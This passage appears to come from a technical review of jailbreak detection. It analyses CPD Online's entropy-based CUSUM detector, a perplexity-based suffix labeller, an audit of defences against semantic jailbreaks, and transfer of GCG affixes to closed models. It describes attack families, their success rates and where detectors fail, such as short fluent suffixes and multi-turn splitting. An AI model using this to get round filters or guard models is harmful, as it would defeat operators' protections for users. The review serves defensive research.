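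A 40-token prompt has about a trillion possible labellings, but the method doesn't need to try them all. It goes through the prompt once, and at each token it keeps only the lowest objective value so far if that token is ordinary and the lowest if it is adversarial. It then works backwards to recover the labels. Its running time is proportional to the length of the prompt.

The first token would often cause a false alarm because it has no preceding context, so the researchers exclude it by giving it the same cost under both labels.

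The second version, a probabilistic graphical model, uses the same costs but gives probabilities instead of firm labels. The probability of a labelling is proportional to exp(−cost). In the example, labelling the suffix adversarial lowers the cost by 8, which makes that labelling e⁸ ≈ 3,000 times as probable as one with no adversarial tokens. The chance that a given token is adversarial is the sum of the probabilities of all labellings that mark it adversarial, and the chance that the prompt contains any adversarial text is the sum for all labellings that mark at least one token adversarial.

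For one prompt with a GCG suffix, the calculated probability that the prompt contained no adversarial text was about 10⁻²⁷. Such figures depend on the simplifying assumption that attackers choose tokens uniformly, so they are better treated as scores than as real probabilities.

### How well it marks gibberish

Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 without, using the smallest GPT-2 to calculate the surprises. Both versions classified all 214 prompts correctly and marked most of the suffix tokens.

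| Measure, counted in tokens | Optimisation | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Detection rate | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| F1 | 93.5% | 94.0% |

At these rates, the optimisation version would mark nearly all of a 28-token suffix, but also about three tokens of the request. Deleting the marked tokens would usually remove the suffix but might damage the end of the request.

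Choosing λ and μ separately for each scoring model raised the token F1 to about 98% with the smallest GPT-2 and to over 99.7% with four versions of Llama 2. The researchers searched 861 combinations and don't mention using separate prompts for the search, so these scores may be somewhat optimistic. Even so, the small model is good enough to find GCG suffixes, and it runs on an ordinary processor with less than a gigabyte of memory.

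The perfect scores for whole prompts are less informative. The prompts without suffixes came from the same source as the attacks, so the test lacked the variety of everyday messages, code and other languages that causes most false alarms in perplexity filters. Zero errors in 107 prompts is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%.

This method fails on fluent suffixes. The earlier sentence about the ferry had an average surprise of 3.5 nats per token, so in the example above, labelling it adversarial would add 4.5 nats per token. No penalty for changing labels could make that worthwhile. Hu and colleagues, who presented the method at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, list high perplexity among its assumptions.

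### Entropy and surprise

CPD Online, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented at the 2026 conference ICML, uses the model's entropy instead of its surprise. (CPD stands for change-point detection.) Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it processes the next token:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · log p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This is the average surprise we would expect if the model chose the next token itself. The table gives two examples with a vocabulary of four tokens.

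| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Surprise if the likeliest comes next | Surprise if the least likely comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 4.61 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

In the first row, the model is confident, so the entropy is low even if the next token is very surprising. In the second, the entropy is high but no token is especially surprising. A token therefore affects the entropy at later positions but not at its own.

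Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest why even a fluent suffix might raise the entropy. An attacker has more tokens to choose from that both read naturally and help the attack when the model's next-token predictions are uncertain, whereas almost any change looks strange when they are confident. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

CPD Online needs only the probabilities that the model calculates while processing the prompt, whereas SENTRY, the detector of Rubenbauer and colleagues, has to generate part of an answer before it can measure uncertainty.

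### A baseline from the system prompt

Normal entropy varies from model to model, so the detector needs a baseline to compare the user's message with. CPD Online uses the fixed system prompt that comes before every message in a given chatbot. It assumes that ordinary requests have about the same entropy as the system prompt.

The detector takes the median of the system prompt's entropies, then the median distance from that median. It multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. Calling the two results m and s, it converts each entropy in the user's message into

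Zₜ = (Hₜ − m) / s

Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 6.0. The median is 2.0, and the distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 4.0. The median of those distances is 0.5, so s is about 0.74. A user token with an entropy of 2.9 has a Z of about 1.2. If the detector used the mean and standard deviation instead, the single value of 6.0 would reduce that Z to less than 0.2.

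The baseline requires no training or examples of attacks, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues choose the alarm threshold using labelled attacks and harmless prompts. They warn that harmless prompts unlike those used for calibration could raise false alarms, and recommend checking the false-positive rate in different languages and subjects.

### The running sum

CPD Online then adds up the Z values as it moves through the message:

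Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0

The sum W grows when the entropy is above the baseline and shrinks when it is below, but it never goes below zero. The constant k, which is 0 in the main tests, sets how much excess the detector ignores at each token. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

The next table runs this calculation on two invented messages of ten tokens, with k at 0 and h at 5.

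| Token | Z, lone spike | W | Z, lasting shift | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| 10 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 6.5 |

The spike raises the sum to 4.0, but the following tokens bring it back to zero. In the second message no value is above 1.5, yet the sum passes the threshold at token 9. A detector that used the highest single value would rank the first message above the second.

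To estimate where the suffix begins, CPD Online finds the last token before the alarm at which W was zero and takes the next token. In the second message, this gives token 5, where the shift starts. If W had been slightly above zero at tokens 3 and 4, the estimate would have been too early.

The running sum is a standard method called CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. In classical conditions, CUSUM is provably the fastest way to detect a change at a given rate of false alarms. This guarantee doesn't apply to CPD Online, because successive tokens depend on each other and entropy is only an indirect sign of an attack. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to whole conversations, adding up a risk score from each turn to catch attacks in which no single message looks dangerous enough to flag.

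### A test in which plain perplexity has to fail

Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled 1,012 attacks for each of six open chat models. Each attack is a harmful request followed by a suffix from one of five attack families.

| Family | How it produces suffixes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches over tokens, usually giving gibberish | 200 |
| AutoDAN | Writes a readable suffix one token at a time | 200 |
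| AdvPrompter | Trains a smaller model to write suffixes | 312 |
| BEAST | Keeps and extends the most promising partial suffixes | 100 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | Recombines successful candidates | 200 |

Half of the 1,012 harmless prompts came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of varied instructions. The researchers chose them so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks.

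The researchers wanted to know whether any signal other than plain perplexity remained, so they selected harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This forces plain perplexity down to chance, so its low scores don't indicate how well a plain perplexity filter would work on real traffic, where nobody selects the harmless prompts this way.

Plain perplexity had an F1 of 0.67 on every model, the same as a detector that flagged every prompt. Half of the prompts are attacks, so such a detector would have a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%.

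### Results on six models

For the windowed perplexity filter, the researchers tried five window lengths and reported the best for each model. They chose the alarm thresholds on four-fifths of the prompts, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every prompt.

| Model | Plain perplexity, AUROC | Best windowed filter, F1 / AUROC | CPD Online, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
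| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

CPD Online was clearly better on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-7B, its F1 was higher by only 0.001 and its AUROC was lower, so the result is five wins and a tie, although Alshaalan and Rodrigues count six wins. The margins on the other Vicuna model and both Qwen models are also smaller than the standard deviation of CPD Online's F1 across the five parts of the test, which was 0.08 to 0.11.

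### Where the alarms fell

On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD Online flagged were attacks, and in all of these the alarm came inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were harmless prompts.

| Detector | Alarm before the suffix | Alarm across the boundary | Alarm inside the suffix | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPD Online | 0% | 0% | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Window of 1 token | 1.6% | 12.9% | 46.3% | 39.3% |
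| Window of 5 tokens | 0.1% | 23.0% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| Window of 10 tokens | 0% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 39.9% |
| Window of 15 tokens | 0% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 33.7% |
| Window of 20 tokens | 0% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 45.1% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the windowed filters. Their windows lie end to end, so one window can contain both the end of the request and the start of the suffix. That window counts as crossing the boundary even when the suffix caused the alarm. CPD Online raises its alarm at a single token, usually after the sum has been growing for some time, so the alarm is more likely to fall inside the suffix.

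For the same reason, the position of the alarm doesn't indicate where the suffix begins. The estimate of the starting point comes from the last zero before the alarm, and the 79.6% doesn't measure its accuracy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not report how far the estimated starts were from the true ones, so an operator who wanted to cut out the suffix would have to test the estimate's accuracy first.

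Combining these shares with the F1 scores, we estimate that CPD Online caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts at the thresholds used. The 15-token window, the best for this model, caught about 83% of the attacks and flagged about 42% of the harmless prompts. CPD Online raises about half as many false alarms, but still far too many for an operator who refuses every flagged prompt. If 100 of 100,000 real prompts were attacks, the same rates would give about 85 real alarms and 22,000 false ones. Real traffic might produce fewer false alarms, since the researchers picked harmless prompts that were hard to tell from attacks.

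### Accumulation matters more than entropy

CPD Online replaces the surprise used in windowed perplexity with entropy, and it adds values up instead of averaging them within a window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested each change separately on LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | Surprise, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

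Replacing the window with a running sum raised F1 by 0.14 with surprise and by 0.12 with entropy. Using entropy instead of surprise made the detector worse with either method. The improvement over windowed perplexity therefore comes from the running sum, and a running sum of surprise would have been a better detector than CPD Online, which sums entropy.

They write that they kept entropy because its baseline can be computed from the system prompt, while a baseline for surprise cannot. It isn't clear why not, since surprise can also be measured for each token of the system prompt. Perhaps system prompts and user messages differ more in surprise than in entropy.

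Surprise can work well in a test where average surprise is useless, as the following example shows. Both prompts have 40 tokens and a perplexity of exp(3) ≈ 20, and the running sum counts surprise above a baseline of 3.

| Prompt | First 20 tokens | Last 20 tokens | Average surprise | Highest running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly surprising question | 3 each | 3 each | 3 | 0 |
| Plain request with fluent suffix | 2 each | 4 each | 3 | 20 |

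An average over the whole prompt misses the suffix because the plain request dilutes it. A window would detect the change too, but it uses only the tokens inside it, while the running sum uses the whole suffix and does not require the operator to guess its length. This matters in real text, where surprise varies so much from token to token that a small shift becomes clear only over many tokens.

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) supports focusing on change over time. It calculates entropies from the model's middle layers instead of its final output. Average entropy separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts relatively poorly, but a steady rise or fall in entropy across the prompt distinguished them consistently.

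### Short suffixes and long prompts

Because the method sums Z over tokens, a shorter suffix needs a higher average Z to reach the threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues illustrate the method on LLaMA-2-7B with a threshold of 43.9. A suffix with an average Z of 1 would need 44 tokens to reach it from zero, and a 10-token suffix would need an average Z of about 4.4. Their charts show the sum rising abruptly for GCG and more gradually for fluent suffixes, so a short fluent suffix should be the hardest to catch.

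Long harmless prompts have the opposite problem. Even if the Z values only fluctuate around zero, the sum will sometimes drift upwards by chance, and it can drift further in a longer prompt. If the values were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest sum in a prompt of n tokens would average about 1.25 · √n, which is 12.5 for 100 tokens, 40 for 1,000 and 56 for 2,000. By this rough calculation, a typical harmless document of 2,000 tokens would set off the alarm.

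A positive k would counteract the drift, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to small shifts. The researchers tried three values.

| Model | F1, k = −0.5 | F1, k = 0 | F1, k = 0.5 | Best windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
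| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

CPD Online did worse than windowed perplexity on both Vicuna models with k at 0.5, but had its best F1 on every model with k at −0.5. The negative setting adds half a point per token to every prompt's score, so the score partly measures length. The benchmark matches harmless prompts to attacks by perplexity but not by length, so if the attacks were longer on average, some of the detector's success could come from their length.

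### Unseen attacks and unusual prompts

An operator has to set the threshold using known attacks. To simulate a new attack, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack family at a time, chose the threshold using the others, and tested it on the omitted family and the harmless prompts.

| Families in the test | CPD Online, F1 | Best windowed filter, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter | 0.49 | 0.51 |
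| The same and BEAST | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| All five | 0.47 | 0.48 |

CPD Online's lead disappeared. Much of the general fall in F1 comes from the mix of prompts. Each test keeps all the harmless prompts but has only 100 to 312 attacks, which lowers precision for both detectors. The comparison slightly favours the windowed filter, because the researchers picked its best window for each test after seeing the results. With k at −0.5, CPD Online regained a small lead, with an F1 of 0.51 against the filter's 0.48 for all five families.

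The AUROC scores of CPD Online and windowed perplexity remained similar on unseen attacks, at nearly 0.9 with k at −0.5, so both could still rank most of these attacks above most harmless prompts. The results therefore give no reason to choose CPD Online over windowed perplexity for detecting new attacks.

CPD Online's advantage over the windowed filter grows when harmless prompts are unusually hard to predict, as technical or multilingual text can be. The researchers tested this with new harmless prompts whose perplexities were two or three times those of the original ones. Averaged over the six models, CPD Online's F1 rose slightly from 0.814 to 0.822, while the windowed filter's fell from 0.773 to 0.744.

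A smaller test on LLaMA-2-7B, with 724 attacks from three families, showed a larger gap. When the harmless prompts had three times the perplexity, the 15-token window had to flag 99% of them to reach its best F1. CPD Online flagged 18% of them and caught 84% of the attacks. The researchers chose new thresholds each time, so an operator would have to recalibrate when traffic changed to get the same benefit.

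They also compared CPD Online with SPD, a trained detector that likewise needs only one pass of the model. CPD Online had an F1 of 0.82 against SPD's 0.78 on an earlier set of prompts, and 0.98 against 0.90 on the data released with SPD. They describe this as a supporting comparison and leave a full comparison for later. CPD Online's F1 differed by 0.16 between the two datasets, which shows how much these scores depend on the test set.

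### Screening prompts for a guard model

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested CPD Online as a gate in front of LLaMA Guard, a guard model from Meta. Prompts that scored below the gate's threshold went straight to the chatbot.

The test stream had 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks. The harmless prompts again had unusually high perplexity. The table gives the settings that saved the most calls without reducing the best F1, rounded to two decimals.

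| Setup | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| With a windowed perplexity gate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| With CPD Online as the gate | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| With a windowed perplexity gate | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |
| With CPD Online as the gate | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |

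At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, the savings were only 22.3% and 16.7%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use these lower figures in their summary for general readers, where they write that the gate does not weaken protection.

That is true of F1, but the gate lets some attacks through. With LLaMA Guard 1 and the larger saving, the detection rate fell from 85% to 82%, or about 22 more missed attacks in this stream. It also had roughly 45 fewer false alarms and 7,301 fewer calls to the guard, each taking about 0.55 seconds on a data-centre GPU. An operator who cares more about missed attacks may not want this trade.

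The savings also depend on every attack in the stream having a suffix. A harmful request without one may have ordinary entropy throughout, in which case the gate would let it skip the guard model. In a real chatbot, the guard also has to catch these requests, so an operator would need to measure how many of them the gate lets through before using it to save calls.

### Requirements and open questions

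CPD Online needs the model's full probabilities for each token to calculate entropies. A company that runs its own model can do this with little extra work, but a customer who gets only text from a closed model cannot. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that repeated sampling might provide an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but leave this to future work.

The experiments cover only suffixes. The sum could also rise over a prefix at the start of the message and fall again during the request, but this needs testing because prefixes and suffixes can affect a model differently. It is also unclear how the method would handle instructions hidden in web pages or other material that the model retrieves.

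A change in entropy doesn't show whether a passage is relevant to the request. Entropy might also change partway through a harmless message, for example when a user asks a question and then pastes in a poem. CPD Online could mark the poem as a suffix even though it is part of the request.

The largest gap is the lack of an adaptive attack designed to get past CPD Online, although some of the GCG suffixes were designed to get past LLaMA Guard as well as the chatbot. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers could try to keep the entropy close to the baseline. How much this would weaken an attack depends on whether fluent suffixes need high entropy to work or whether high entropy is only a by-product of the search, as high perplexity was for GCG.

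## Jailbreaks that have no affix

A semantic jailbreak hides a harmful request in ordinary language. It might make the request part of a story, give the model a character to play, or spread the request over several messages. There is no separate string for a filter to flag or remove. Alon and Kamfonas's perplexity classifier missed every human-written jailbreak in its 2023 test. A 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested newer models and more kinds of defence.

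### Six defences and 100 prompts

For the audit, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and tested them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the pattern they expected from each defence if its main assumption was false. They used Llama Guard 3, a guard model, to judge the answers, and three people checked some of its judgements.

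Three of the defences make several altered copies of a prompt and take a majority vote on the results. SmoothLLM changes random characters in ten copies. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and has the model fill the gaps. Semantic smoothing (Ji et al.) makes seven reworded copies. The table gives the attack success rate for these three defences and for the perplexity filter and erase-and-check.

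| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check | SmoothLLM | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% | 20% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% | 43% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
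| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | 13.3% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

None of the five lowered the average by more than 2.7 percentage points.

The sixth defence monitors a conversation and adds up the signs of harm after each turn. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 6,000 conversations that split a harmful request over four turns. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor caught only 306 of these (12%). It also flagged 15% of the other conversations. The researchers count these as false positives, but the conversations appear to be failed attacks rather than harmless chats, so the 15% doesn't indicate how often the monitor would flag ordinary users.

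### Why the perplexity filter found nothing

The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records come from only 100 prompts, each counted once per model at each of five thresholds. A prompt below the lowest threshold is also below the other four. If the same model scored every prompt, the result therefore shows only that 100 prompts fell below one threshold, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

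Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks' perplexity was at or below that of harmless text, whereas the filter relies on attacks having higher perplexity. They call this an inverted boundary. If they are right, a threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag most harmless prompts.

Length probably explains much of the inversion. The first words of a text are hard to predict, and they count for less in the average when the text is long. Human-written jailbreaks averaged 677 tokens in *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods, while the bare harmful questions averaged 15. The prompts in the audit averaged about 400 tokens.

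Suppose that the first 20 tokens of any prompt have a surprise of 5 nats each and later tokens have 3 nats each. A 15-token question then has a perplexity of exp(5) ≈ 148, while a 396-token story has a perplexity of exp(1,228/396) ≈ 22. The story's perplexity is much lower even if the two are equally well written.

If jailbreaks without an affix always had lower perplexity than harmless prompts, an operator could reverse the rule and flag prompts with unusually low perplexity. NVIDIA's length check already does something similar, but it also flags many harmless prompts.

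### Nothing to erase

Letting erase-and-check erase more of the prompt did not lower the attack success rate, which was 13.16% whether it could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end. The 50% limit was about 198 tokens, ten times the 20 tokens that Kumar and colleagues allowed in most of their tests.

The guarantee of erase-and-check holds only if one of the cuts leaves the plain harmful request. A role-play jailbreak usually begins with the story, so cutting from the end leaves a shorter story with the same characters and permission to ignore the rules. The safety filter still has to recognise the harmful request within the story.

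The labels for the shortened texts fit this explanation. In all 1,800 records, the shortened versions of a prompt were either all labeled safe or all labeled unsafe. A suffix attack should often produce a mixture, as in the earlier phishing example.

In 283 records, every version was unsafe, and Pratap and colleagues count 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. It is unclear why, because erase-and-check flags a prompt if the filter labels even one version harmful. If the unsafe labels came from the filter, the defence should have flagged all 283.

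### Weaknesses of the audit

The audit defines a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt with perplexity in the normal range and no compact part whose removal would disarm it. This definition selects prompts that a perplexity filter can't catch and that have no affix for erase-and-check to isolate. Fixing the two main predictions in advance was good practice, but the definition made them almost certain to hold.

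The audit's perplexity detector was a "token-ratio" detector with windows of ten tokens and thresholds from 2 to 10, whereas Alon and Kamfonas's classifier used the perplexity and length of the whole prompt. The audit's thresholds are probably multiples of some baseline, since ordinary English usually has a perplexity above 10.

If so, it is surprising that the detector never raised an alarm. Ten tokens with a surprise of 3 nats each have a perplexity of about 20. Replacing one of them with a rare word with a surprise of 10 nats doubles the perplexity to exp(3.7) ≈ 40. Prompts of 400 tokens full of invented characters should contain many such words. The baseline may have been very high, or the detector may not have worked properly. Running the detector on a few GCG prompts would have helped settle this, but the audit included none. The audit also gives no perplexities for the attacks or for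 harmless text, so readers can't check the inversion.

Some of the changes in attack success can't come from the defences. With a perplexity filter that detected no attacks, Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11% and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5%. Pratap and colleagues mention that a token-ratio heuristic filtered 803 records without a score above the threshold, and they don't explain how this fits with zero detections. That filtering might account for Phi-4's fall, but a filter that only blocks prompts can't make Gemma answer more of them.

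DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check has the same problem. Some variation between runs is normal, because models often give different answers to the same prompt and the judge can make mistakes. But if a rate can rise by 11 points for reasons unrelated to the defence, the differences of 2 or 3 points between the averages mean very little.

The audit made 30 comparisons between defended and undefended models without correcting for their number, which weakens the claim that defences can make models less safe. The main example is Phi-4, whose attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, with a p-value of about 0.03. The statistical evidence is much stronger for Granite, where self-denoised smoothing lowered the rate from 56% to 28%.

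Without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so only the results for the other two, Phi-4 and Granite, provide evidence about whether the defences reduce harm. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single messages, an operator gains more from choosing a well-trained model than from adding a defence. This conclusion doesn't extend to conversations. DeepSeek refused every single-message attack but complied with 76% of the attacks that split the request over four turns.

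The attackers were not adaptive, since they used public prompts and did not know which defence they faced. This makes the perplexity filter's failure worse, because the attackers were not trying to evade it. It also makes the success of the four models that refused everything less impressive, because their developers may have trained them on the same public prompts.

### Attackers can choose another method

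Pratap and colleagues describe the perplexity result as "a deployment failure rather than a design failure". In their view, the filter works on the attacks it was built for but not on others. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an independent benchmark, supports this view. Against Vicuna behind a perplexity filter, GCG succeeded 3% of the time, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded 90% of the time.

This defence of the filter is fair to its designers but doesn't help an operator much, because attackers choose which method to use. They also have good reason to avoid GCG, which took about 36 hours to run on the full test set in *JailbreakRadar*. The paper counts the time needed to copy a human-written jailbreak as zero.

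*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares the amount of computation required by GCG, the rewriting attack PAIR and fixed templates such as role-play. Each method had ten steps per request. The table gives the success rate and then the average number of operations, in trillions, needed to succeed on half of the requests.

| Model | GCG | Rewriting (PAIR) | Fixed templates |
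|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% / 20 | 99% / 16 | 99% / 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% / 400 | 97% / 39 | 94% / 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% / not reached | 98% / 31 | 86% / 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% / 189 | 75% / 45 | 83% / 25 |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, while templates needed less than three times as much. An attacker whose GCG attack was blocked could switch to templates, which need less compute and, on these models, are at least as successful.

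The comparison is somewhat unfair to GCG. Jain and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, so ten steps give it little chance to find its best suffix. The comparison also counts a separate search for every request, while an attacker can reuse a universal suffix with almost no extra computation.

Detectors that judge what a prompt asks for don't depend on finding an affix. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one built from a language-model agent and tested on role-play templates as well as GCG. The detector caught 93% of the jailbreaks on ChatGLM3-6B from the prompt alone, and it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. At those rates, 100 attacks among 100,000 prompts would produce about 93 real alarms and 1,600 false ones. NVIDIA's prefix and suffix check would raise far fewer false alarms, but it looks for a much narrower kind of attack.

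### Optimised affixes against recent open models

GCG hardly worked in some recent studies. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests, found GCG ineffective on both models and used readable suffixes instead. Harmful requests reworded to look harmless succeeded 70% of the time on each model.

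Other researchers have had more success with GCG on the same two models. Ben-Tov and colleagues found suffixes for Gemma2-2B that worked on up to 60% of requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, a universal suffix in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) produced an average harmfulness of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure Yeo and colleagues report may therefore be due more to how they ran the search than to the models, which both date from 2024.

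The same universal attack failed on two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They stopped refusing, but their answers were about unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. A test that checked only for refusals would have counted these answers as successful attacks.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The attack succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of harmful coding requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The search tested about 20,000 candidates per request, compared with the 513,000 evaluations that Jain and colleagues allowed, so a longer search might do better.

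Rewriting worked much better on GPT-OSS-20B. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), four rounds of rewriting in plain language succeeded on 15 of 38 harmful requests (39%), mostly through role-play. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is large enough that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

Safety training can reduce one weakness and increase another. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. They found that this training lowered the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They attribute this to training on attacks in natural language, which left the model vulnerable to strings that don't resemble language. An operator of such a model would have more reason to keep a perplexity filter, even if most attackers prefer plain language.

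### Affixes against closed models

To use GCG against a closed model, an attacker has to find the affix on an open model and hope that it transfers. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested this with affixes optimised on Qwen3-4B. They used prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, with affixes on both sides of the hidden instruction. They kept only cases in which the affix had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time.

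| Model | Affix made for one task | Affix made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The affixes kept about half of their effect within the Qwen3 family but almost none on the models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models might still be vulnerable to an affix optimised on their own gradients, which outsiders can't obtain. Readable injections also rarely worked on GPT-5, with the best rewriting method succeeding less than 5% of the time.

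Companies can also block affixes after researchers publish them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a published set of GCG suffixes had worked on nearly half of the requests to GPT-3.5, but worked only about 5% of the time on GPT models by June 2024. It suggests that safety patches are the likely cause. A patch that blocks known suffixes may do little against new ones.

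Jailbreaks in plain language still work on newer models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. An attacking model that searched through many rewritings succeeded on 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% of the requests respectively. Fixed disguises, such as codes and standard role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested with them.

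Public role-play prompts like those in the audit may therefore be nearly as outdated against such models as published GCG suffixes. The rewritten requests succeeded more often because the attacking model could respond to each refusal. Franco did not test optimised affixes, so the study doesn't show whether one could still work on these three models.
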